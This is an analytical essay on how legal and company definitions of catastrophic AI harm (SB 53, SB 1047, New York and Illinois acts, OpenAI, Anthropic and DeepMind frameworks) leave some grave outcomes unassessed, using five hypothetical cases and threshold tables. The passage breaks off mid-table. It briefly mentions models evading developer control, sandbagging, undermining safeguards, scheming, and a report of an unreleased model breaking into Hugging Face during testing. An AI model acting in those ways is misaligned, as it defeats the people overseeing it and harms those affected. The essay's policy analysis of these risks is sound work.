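# Narrow harm definitions in AI risk assessment and the catastrophes they leave out

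## Harm, risk and catastrophe, and how a definition decides what is assessed

AI risk assessment means finding out what damage an AI system could do and how likely that damage is. AI companies, governments and outside evaluators carry it out, mostly on the largest general-purpose models, and California and the European Union now legally require parts of it. Assessors can't look for every kind of damage at once, so they start from a harm definition, which is the set of conditions an outcome must meet before a law, company policy or evaluation treats it as a harm that must be assessed. Typical conditions are a number of deaths, a sum of money, a place on a list of weapons or crimes, or the absence of human supervision. A narrow definition gives engineers something definite to test, but it can leave out a catastrophe that happens in some other way.

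### Hazard, risk and catastrophe

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, events, consequences and risks, terms that everyday speech runs together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) collects definitions in which a hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is a change in circumstances, and a consequence is the event's effect on the things people are trying to protect. Risk includes all three, together with their likelihood. In the paper's example, a model's knowledge of biological weapons is the hazard, the release of a pathogen is the event, and mass injury and death are the consequence. The same knowledge may serve medical research and never hurt anyone, so an assessor who tests what a model knows about pathogens is measuring a hazard and needs a further argument to establish a risk.

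Harm is a broad term that, for Chin, covers physical, emotional, economic and environmental harm, as well as loss of autonomy. Catastrophe is narrower, but sources disagree on how large one must be. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, reserves the term "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Chin has in mind something like several million deaths, or a severe disruption of the political order. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Grey and Segerie define a catastrophe as affecting roughly a tenth of humanity while still allowing recovery. That is over ten million times California's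 figure, though Grey and Segerie count everyone affected and California counts only the dead and seriously injured. Of these thresholds, only California's has the force of law. From here on, "catastrophic risk" has California's meaning unless otherwise stated.

An existential catastrophe is one without recovery. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts such catastrophes by whether humanity is locked into a world without people, a world without civilization, or a world in which civilization survives in a terrible form. All three fit the book's definition, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Only extinction requires that everyone die. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential catastrophe* points out that the species could survive indefinitely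 without realizing its potential. Grey and Segerie give two versions that involve AI, a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove and a permanent loss of human power to advanced systems, and the death toll from either could be zero.

An existential catastrophe also doesn't have to be sudden. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay on Ord's terms, applies the word to slow-moving cases too, and cites his treatment of climate change. In such cases, the catastrophe would occur when people's actions made the disaster nearly certain, though the disaster might lie far in the future. Philosophers have not settled the definition. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys the options, including whether the term should refer to how things in fact turn out or to a collapse in humanity's prospects, and whether to measure that collapse as lost potential or lost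 expected value. The choice matters in practice because, if a collapse in prospects is enough, a catastrophe can happen before anyone notices any damage.

### Five test cases

Definitions are easier to compare when applied to concrete outcomes. The five outcomes below are hypothetical, and most people would consider all of them grave.

- **Case A.** A group uses an AI model to make a pathogen and releases it. Four hundred people die.
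- **Case B.** Two thousand hospitals use the same model, and over two years it contributes to three deaths in each of them. The total is 6,000 deaths.
- **Case C.** An AI agent controls a power grid, and a human operator approves each of its actions. The agent misreads its data, and the resulting blackout kills 300 people.
- **Case D.** Rival states cut human review from their AI-assisted warning systems, each because the others have done so. A false alarm then starts a war.
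- **Case E.** Over 20 years, firms and governments hand their work to AI. The change kills nobody and breaks no law, and at the end of it people can no longer change course.

### From statute to release decision

The definition of harm in a law matters because other duties depend on it. In SB 53, all the assessment duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The law requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) to write and publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how they mitigate that risk, and how they review the assessments when deciding whether to deploy. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

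OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, in response to the law and to serve its obligations in the EU. The framework repeats the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, and the requirement that they arise from a single incident, within a somewhat broader definition. OpenAI then narrows this definition to four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For most of these, it defines capability tiers. Before deployment, it runs evaluations that measure proxies for whether a model has reached a new tier. If the risk remaining after safeguards is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards.

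These results do shape releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated all three models in the family as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and found none of them High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose safeguards to match. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) describes new internal safeguards and a phased rollout as the consequence.

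Under the same steps, the risk of the 6,000 deaths in case B is not a catastrophic risk, because the deaths do not come from one incident and a hospital model's errors are not on California's list of dangerous conduct. Medical error also does not fit naturally into any of OpenAI's four categories, so it has no tier, no evaluation that measures progress towards one, and no result for the people who decide on release to weigh. OpenAI may well test its models' medical accuracy for other reasons, but this procedure has no threshold that a bad score would cross.

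A framework can also list an outcome but give it little weight in assessment. Harmful manipulation is one of the four categories, yet OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and gives no developed tiers. It argues that monitoring after release suits the problem better than testing beforehand, which is reasonable for something like an influence campaign, where the harm depends on who is using the model and on what scale. But this leaves manipulation with little bearing on whether a model is released. Nuclear weapons are in a similar position because, as OpenAI notes, nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. The company builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats.

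Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, proposes US federal rules that would define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53 and prioritize four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers would test for these four risks, six-monthly risk reports would cover them, and outside evaluators would give their own view of them. A finding of significant danger could lead to fines or a ban on further deployment only if it fell under one of the four. Anthropic expects the list to need adjusting over time.

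In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the 12 companies monitored between two and four risk domains. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% on explaining why they had excluded others. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on having a process to identify new risk domains. The scores cover only what is in the documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more in private than it commits to on paper. The scores also predate the current OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks. Still, careless drafting is unlikely to explain why all 12 companies scored so low on identifying new risk domains.

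A company can keep a second, wider definition alongside the legal one. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems as examples. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document, which it says covers cyber offense, the four weapon types, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Case E plausibly fits the voluntary wording, but the case would still need a threshold and a test before it could affect a release.

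### Conditions that must all hold

Most harm definitions count an outcome only if it meets every condition, so adding a condition can only narrow the definition. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a capability closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new (existing tools could not already produce it) and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A risk that meets only four of these five conditions can at most become a subject for research. SB 53 also requires every condition to be met, but it widens the definition by allowing alternatives within some of them. The harm must be large enough, come from a single incident and involve one of three listed kinds of conduct by the model, but it may consist of deaths, injuries or property damage.

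The narrowing is easy to underestimate because each condition looks mild on its own. Suppose AI could cause 1,000 different grave outcomes, and a definition has five conditions. All the figures here are invented, and the table assumes that meeting one condition does not change an outcome's chance of meeting another.

| Condition added | Share of outcomes that meet it | Outcomes still covered |
|---|---|---|
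| None | – | 1,000 |
| Severity (enough deaths or damage) | 80% | 800 |
| Category (on the list) | 75% | 600 |
| Intent (someone meant harm, or no human was supervising) | 70% | 420 |
| Cause (traceable to one model) | 80% | 336 |
| Time (one incident, felt at once) | 75% | 252 |

No single condition removes more than 30% of the outcomes, but together the five remove about 75%. The share left is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.252, regardless of the order in which the conditions are applied.

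The coverage estimate depends on the assumption that failures are independent. If all the failures fell on the same outcomes, the definition would still cover 700 of the 1,000, the number that pass the strictest condition. If they were spread as widely as possible, it could cover none, since the five failure rates add up to 120%. Real failures probably cluster. Chin describes risks along several dimensions and classifies the weapons risk as intentional, caused by a single agent, and linear, meaning that misuse leads directly to harm. A harm that grows out of many parties' interactions tends to differ on all three. Clustering leaves total coverage higher than the table suggests, but it also means that the definition excludes a whole family of related outcomes, and relaxing one condition will not bring them back. Without the single-incident requirement, for example, case B would still fail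 on category, and case E fails nearly every condition.

### False exclusion and false inclusion

A definition of harm can err by leaving out a grave outcome (a false exclusion) or by including a minor or irrelevant one (a false inclusion). Identifying either error requires judging how grave an outcome is without relying on the definition, so people who judge gravity differently will count the errors differently.

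Reducing one error usually increases the other. Grey and Segerie report that the AI Incident Database holds over 1,000 real cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, from car crashes to biased hiring. A definition with no severity condition would cover all of them, and each kind of harm would need its own threshold, tests, safeguards and reports. OpenAI defends its high bar on these grounds. It wants the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and it addresses many smaller harms by other means. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, leaves out autonomous self-replication for a different reason. Stelling and colleagues quote its view that research on such risks often lacks clear threat models and developed methods.

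The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the opposite view in *What Is AI Safety?*. They argue that the field should include every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI and judge each on its merits, without first sorting harms into catastrophic and ordinary. They are writing about a research field, though, and its boundaries can be loose. A statute that exposes companies to fines of up to $1 million per violation needs a clearer boundary, so that developers can tell in advance what it covers.

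A false inclusion is also easier to discover than a false exclusion, because it quickly results in tests and reports that a company can point to as wasted effort. Nobody has the job of looking for false exclusions, so they produce no paperwork and may go unnoticed until the harm occurs. Regular review of the definition would help. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to its definition of "catastrophic risk".

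## The definitions of catastrophic harm in law and company policy

New York and Illinois have copied the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 almost word for word, and OpenAI has adopted its figures. The definition is narrower in most respects than the one in SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. The differences show what legislators gave up to get a law enacted.

### SB 53 clause by clause

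Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. It defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence followed by three exclusions, and a separate section adds a fourth.

The definition applies only to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total. A model below that threshold can't create a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, however dangerous the model is. The legislature conceded in its findings that such models might one day pose serious risks and need separate legislation.

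A developer must assess a "foreseeable and material risk", but the act defines neither adjective. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person could anticipate it, and material if it is large enough to matter to a decision. Neither word sets a probability threshold, so two developers could both estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster and disagree about whether the law covers it.

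The risk must be that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model will "materially contribute" to the harm. These four activities cover most of a model's life, so a model that never leaves the company can still create a catastrophic risk, as can one that thieves might copy from the company's servers. The model doesn't have to be the only or main cause of the harm, but the act doesn't specify how large a contribution must be to count as material.

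The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property damage and losses above $1 billion. Deaths and injuries presumably count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. Property can be tangible or intangible, which would seem to include money and data as well as buildings. The act doesn't define "serious injury" or provide for raising the dollar figure with inflation.

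The harm must also arise "from a single incident", but the act does not define "incident", so what counts as one is unclear. The phrase seems to cover deaths and injuries as well as property damage, though grammatically it could apply to the damage alone. That narrower reading would be strange, because the list of dangerous conduct is attached to the same phrase and would then apply only to property damage. Any 51 deaths to which a frontier model materially contributed would count, whatever the model had been doing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary of the near-identical Illinois act, puts a comma before the phrase, so that it covers all three kinds of harm.

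Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things:

1. Giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft here includes getting hold of property by deception.
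3. Evading the control of its developer or user.

The oversight condition applies only to the second item. A model that helps a terrorist build a weapon counts even if the terrorist directs every step, and a model that evades its developer's control counts even if it commits no crime.

The definition also has three exclusions. The first covers risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". Without that qualification, anything one chatbot provided would count as public when a developer assessed the next. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, but not of state or foreign governments. The third covers harm from a frontier model in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute, which adds little because the main sentence of the definition already requires a material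 contribution. The separate section provides that a loss in the value of equity is not a loss of property. If hackers crippled a company and its shares fell by $5 billion, none of that fall would count toward the $1 billion threshold.

In case A, a group uses a model to make a pathogen, and 400 people die. The harm is large enough to meet the law's threshold and comes from one release of the pathogen, so whether the law covers the risk depends on how good the model's help was and whether the group could have found much the same information in a textbook.

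SB 53's whistleblower protections repeat the definition with one change. The risk may come from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes or uses, including one below the 10²⁶ threshold. The act can therefore protect an employee who reports a danger that it does not require the company to assess.

### SB 1047 and its open clause

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, but their central term changed. An early draft of SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, used "hazardous capability". The version that both houses passed in August 2024 used "critical harm", and SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk". Under the safety engineering definitions that Chin collects, the first term describes a hazard, the second a consequence, and the third a risk.

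The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) listed four kinds of critical harm that a covered model might cause or "materially enable":

1. Mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The model could either carry out the attacks or give precise instructions for them.
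3. The same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The crime had to be one in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and soliciting or abetting such a crime also counted.
4. "Other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to the first three.

The fourth item made SB 1047's list of critical harms open-ended, because it covered grave harms that the legislature hadn't named. Developers would have had to write a procedure for testing, with reasonable care, whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of these harms as well as the named ones. The early draft of the bill already had a version of this clause, covering "other comparably severe threats". SB 53 has no such clause, so its definition excludes any harm, whatever its size, that involves none of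 the three kinds of conduct it lists.

SB 53 is narrower in other ways. The harm must come from a single incident, while SB 1047 had no such rule and expressly counted a "series of cyberattacks". SB 53 covers a model's actions only if there is no meaningful oversight, but SB 1047 also covered actions under limited oversight. SB 53 names four crimes, whereas SB 1047 included every Penal Code crime that requires a certain state of mind, such as intent or recklessness. SB 53's damage threshold is also twice as high, though SB 1047's would have risen with inflation from 2026.

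In some places, however, SB 53 covers more than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 never defined "mass casualties", so 51 serious injuries, which meet SB 53's threshold, might not have qualified. Its cyberattack clause protected only critical infrastructure, while SB 53 covers an unsupervised cyberattack on any target. SB 53 also makes evading control a separate category. A radiological device that contaminated a port but injured nobody would not have met SB 1047's weapons clause, which required mass casualties, and would have had to qualify under "other grave harms". Under SB 53, the same event counts if the damage exceeds $1 billion.

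The two definitions also served different purposes. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their methods and results and to report incidents. An open-ended clause would have been a bigger burden under SB 1047, because a developer that misjudged its scope could have released a model unlawfully.

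After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and SB 53 was meant to put the group's June 2025 report into law. Legislators narrowed the bill further before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. They folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk. They added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity, although SB 1047 already had a version of the public information exclusion. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million a year. The committee called the result "much narrower than its predecessor". Anthropic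 supported the bill, and two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

### New York and Illinois

The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property or money, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The harm could involve the four weapon types, or conduct by a model that would be a crime under New York's penal code.

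Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over that version by proposing to replace nearly all of its text with California's, and legislators won back a handful of stronger provisions before she agreed to sign, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The legislature then passed the rewrite as a separate bill, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

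The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, follows California's clause by clause, including the separate section on equity. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, also treats the definitions as the same. The amendment therefore lowered New York's casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50 and made its list of crimes much shorter.

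Two other provisions of New York's RAISE Act affect how its definition of catastrophic risk will work. One preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for a harm. The other requires the office that administers the act to publish an annual report from 2028, including any updates it recommends to the act. Those updates could extend to the meaning of catastrophic risk, whereas California's annual review covers only the definitions of which models and companies are subject to the law.

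Illinois became the third state with such a law, after California and New York, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act's definition opens with the same words as California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls it "virtually identical" to the other two. The firm's paraphrase lists fraud among the crimes, where California and New York list theft by false pretense. "Fraud" may only be a shorter name for the same thing, but if the act means fraud in general, it covers somewhat more, since not every fraud is a theft.

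Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which California and New York do not require. The audits and the duty to publish a framework begin in 2028. The audits check whether large developers are complying with the act, so they will mostly leave out harms that fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on January 1, 2027, and until then California's is the only one of the three in force.

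### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Companies can choose their own thresholds, and OpenAI's are far higher than the states'. A footnote in version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, sets the casualty threshold for severe harm at "thousands of people" and the damage threshold at "hundreds of billions of dollars." Even at their lowest, 2,000 people and $200 billion, these are 40 times California's casualty figure and 200 times its damage figure. But the footnote covers a broader kind of damage. It refers to economic damage, which would ordinarily include lost output and wages, and it does not exclude losses in share prices.

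Severity is one of the five criteria for a "Tracked Category", a capability that OpenAI measures at each covered release. In full, they are:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable the severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm as the footnote defines it.
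- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those perpetrators using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The fourth criterion resembles California's exclusion for public information. California's exclusion depends on whether people can get a piece of information elsewhere, whereas OpenAI compares the whole outcome with what was possible in 2021. An attack that a government laboratory could have carried out then may still be net new if a novice can now carry it out.

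Three categories meet all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. Self-improvement differs from the other two categories because faster AI research doesn't injure anyone directly. OpenAI is concerned that new capabilities could arrive faster than it can oversee them and keep the system under human control.

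Five more capabilities are "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without yet holding them to the same tests:

- long-range autonomy
- sandbagging, or underperforming on evaluations
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

Several of these overlap with what California's SB 53 covers outright. A model that copies itself and resists shutdown, for example, is evading its developer's control, which is one of the three kinds of conduct in the law. In its framework, OpenAI leaves the same ability for further research because it considers the threat models not mature enough.

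Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of this framework on August 18, 2026, saying that the document, which mostly dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Its Astra model had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and an unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI continued to use Version 2 after the announcement, and its *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, bases Astra's Critical rating on that version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes safeguards for each stage from research to public release, but the company appears not to have published a new version of the framework itself by early December.

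### Definitions written for regulators

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and described the older *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. The newer document says that the older one may define catastrophic risk differently. Both use the phrase "severe harm", which starts at thousands of casualties in the *Preparedness Framework* but includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

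The governance framework also departs from the California text it serves. It counts fatalities but leaves out serious injuries, as the Assembly committee did when it summarized SB 53. But the figures follow the word "including", so they are examples of severe harm, not a minimum. The framework's weapons category covers "attacks or accidents", which could include a legitimate laboratory accidentally releasing a pathogen after following a model's advice. SB 53's item on weapons fits that case less naturally.

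OpenAI also uses the governance framework as its public summary under the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. The Act regulates "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and OpenAI uses the word "systemic" for both these risks and California's catastrophic ones. Harmful manipulation, one of the framework's four categories, probably comes from the EU side, since election interference and influence campaigns have no counterpart among SB 53's three kinds of conduct.

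Where OpenAI's voluntary framework sets a number, Anthropic's voluntary policy relies on the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic".

### The conditions side by side

The table breaks the main definitions into five conditions: severity, category, intent or oversight, cause, and time. California's row also applies to New York and Illinois, except for the doubt about fraud. The *Preparedness Framework* row lists the criteria a risk must meet for OpenAI to track it.

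| Text | Severity | Category | Intent or oversight | Cause | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage; other grave harms of comparable severity | Four weapon types; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; Penal Code crimes; other grave harms (open list) | For crimes only: limited human oversight, and a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Model causes or materially enables the harm | None; a series of cyberattacks counts |
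| California Legislature, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, excluding equity | Help with four weapon types; cyberattacks or four crimes; evading control (closed list) | For cyberattacks and crimes only: no meaningful human oversight | Developer's activity with the model materially contributes; public information excluded | Single incident |
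| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | No general condition | Plausible causal pathway; net new compared with the tools of 2021 | Instantaneous or irremediable |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage | Cyber offense; four weapon types; harmful manipulation; loss of control | No general condition; the four crimes count when the model acts autonomously | Risk from developing, storing, using or deploying the model; material contribution in the example with figures | Single incident, in the example with figures |

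## Casualty and damage thresholds and the single-incident rule

A casualty threshold is the number of deaths or injuries below which a harm does not count. California's SB 53 sets it at more than 50 people and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets it at thousands, and both pair it with a sum of money. SB 53's opening findings don't explain its figure, and OpenAI's footnote explains why the threshold is high but not why it is in the thousands. Older industries have limited deadly accidents for decades, and their regulators usually use two numbers where the AI definitions use one.

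### Limits in older industries

The second number is a likelihood. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a risk threshold as a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year could expect one such failure every 20 years. In the UK nuclear industry, a plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

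The nuclear figures limit individual risk, the chance that one particular person dies. This risk could be the same whether ten people or 10,000 live near a plant, although an explosion would kill far more people if 10,000 lived there. Regulators therefore also limit societal risk, the chance that a single accident kills many people.

Analysts usually present societal risk on a frequency–fatality (F–N) curve, which plots the number of accidents per year that kill N or more people (F) against N. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, fixed one point on such a chart in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if analysts expect such an accident more often than once in 5,000 years. The regulator based this limit on the risk Britain had tolerated from the industrial plants at Canvey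 Island, on the Thames.

Suppose a chemical plant has three possible accidents (the figures are invented):

- a fire that kills 5 people, once in 500 years
- an explosion that kills 60, once in 10,000 years
- a gas release that kills 200, once in 20,000 years

To find the point at N = 50, an analyst adds the frequencies of every accident that kills at least 50 people. The fire kills fewer than that, so the sum is 1/10,000 + 1/20,000 = 0.00015 a year, or about once in 6,700 years. The limit is 0.0002, so the plant passes. If the owner built a second tank with a once-in-10,000-years explosion, the sum would rise to 0.00025, or once in 4,000 years, and the plant would fail.

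Regulators can extend a point like this into a line that covers other death tolls. A common choice is to require accidents with ten times the deaths to be ten times rarer, which would limit accidents with 500 deaths to one in 50,000 years. The Netherlands has used a steeper line for hazardous plants, requiring accidents with ten times the deaths to be a hundred times rarer. The steeper line reflects a judgment that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each.

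The limit line on an F–N curve permits small accidents more often than large ones, but still limits them. California's 50-casualty threshold leaves smaller accidents out of the definition, however often they happen.

AI developers have a fair reason for leaving frequency out of their thresholds. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision, and they warn that a numerical limit could tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. They still recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out which model capabilities would be too dangerous, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

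### Where the AI figures come from

The AI thresholds look more negotiated than calculated. In July 2025, SB 53 still had a threshold of more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing. By early September the number was 50. The dollar threshold stayed at $1 billion, so the implied value per casualty doubled from $10 million to $20 million. OpenAI's figures, taken at their lowest, imply $100 million. The US Department of Transportation uses roughly $13 million per death when it weighs the cost of safety rules. The thresholds need not be read as exchange rates between casualties and dollars, but the implied values would probably be closer together if drafters had derived both numbers in each pair from a common measure of harm.

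In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that set no numerical threshold for harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. DeepMind's researchers argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months checking the argument. They reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in it.

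In another paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), DeepMind researchers had described severe harms as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and deliberately left the threshold open. They excluded any harm that happens regularly. A self-driving car's crash, for instance, would not count, because human drivers have fatal crashes all the time. They included existential catastrophes and left society to judge everything in between.

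A company can reasonably leave the question to society, but doing so left the reviewers without a threshold to check. Barrett and colleagues replied that, until society reaches a consensus, DeepMind has to state what scale of harm its argument covers. To proceed, they based their own threshold on two sources. These were New York's RAISE Act, which sets thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and a scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, which advises on security threats. The "severe" level on that scale means billions of pounds of economic impact, 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The reviewers settled on losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

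Both sources count only harm from a single incident, and the reviewers adopted that rule along with the numbers. The rule suits bombs and explosions, which happen at one time and place. The reviewers explain the numbers but don't argue separately for the rule.

The threshold also excludes one of the review's own examples of severe harm. DeepMind had assumed that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and Barrett and colleagues cite two software failures as especially clear counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million, less than half the review's threshold.

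### What a number leaves out

A threshold can exclude a grave outcome because it causes too few deaths or too little damage, because its deaths are spread over many incidents, or because its harm can't be measured in deaths or dollars. The five test cases cover all three. The table below shows the result of applying only the casualty number and, where there is one, the single-incident rule, with "incident" used in its everyday sense.

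| Case | Deaths | More than 50 casualties in one incident (SB 53) | More than 100 deaths in one incident (DeepMind review) | Thousands of deaths (*Preparedness Framework*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pathogen | 400 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B: hospital model | 6,000, three per hospital | No | No | Yes |
| C: blackout | 300 | Yes | Yes | No |
| D: war by false alarm | Probably thousands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
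| E: work handed to AI | None | No | No | No |

Case B meets OpenAI's casualty threshold but not California's, even though OpenAI's is far higher, because California's definition only counts casualties from a single incident.

An incident that falls below the threshold often doesn't rule out the risk, because assessors consider what could happen as well as what did. The pathogen in case A killed 400 people, but a model that can help make one pathogen might help make a worse one, and OpenAI requires only a plausible threat model that ends in thousands of deaths. The harms that the threshold wrongly excludes are those with a natural limit, such as harms that can never reach beyond one building or one vehicle. SB 53 also drops the number for some purposes. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is injured, the law requires the developer to report it, normally within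 15 days of discovery.

Case E fails all three tests because nobody dies, and changing the casualty threshold would not help. SB 53's test can also be met by damage to property, including intangible property, but political influence and the ability to change course are not property in any ordinary sense. An economist could try to put a price on them, but whether Case E met the threshold would then depend almost entirely on that price.

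Even financial losses can be hard to fit within these definitions. Much of the cost of an outage like CrowdStrike's comes from business that companies lose while their computers are down. This counts as economic damage under OpenAI's footnote, but a court might not regard a cancelled flight as "damage to, or loss of, property". The July 2025 version of SB 53 referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which might have covered such losses more easily.

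### Case B and the counting of incidents

The 6,000 deaths in case B (three in each of 2,000 hospitals over two years) are 120 times the 50-death threshold in California's SB 53. Whether any single incident exceeds that threshold depends on where one incident ends and the next begins, and SB 53 doesn't define "incident". The possible death counts per incident below assume that the deaths are spread evenly over the two years.

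| What counts as one incident | Number of incidents | Deaths in each | More than 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient's death | 6,000 | 1 | No |
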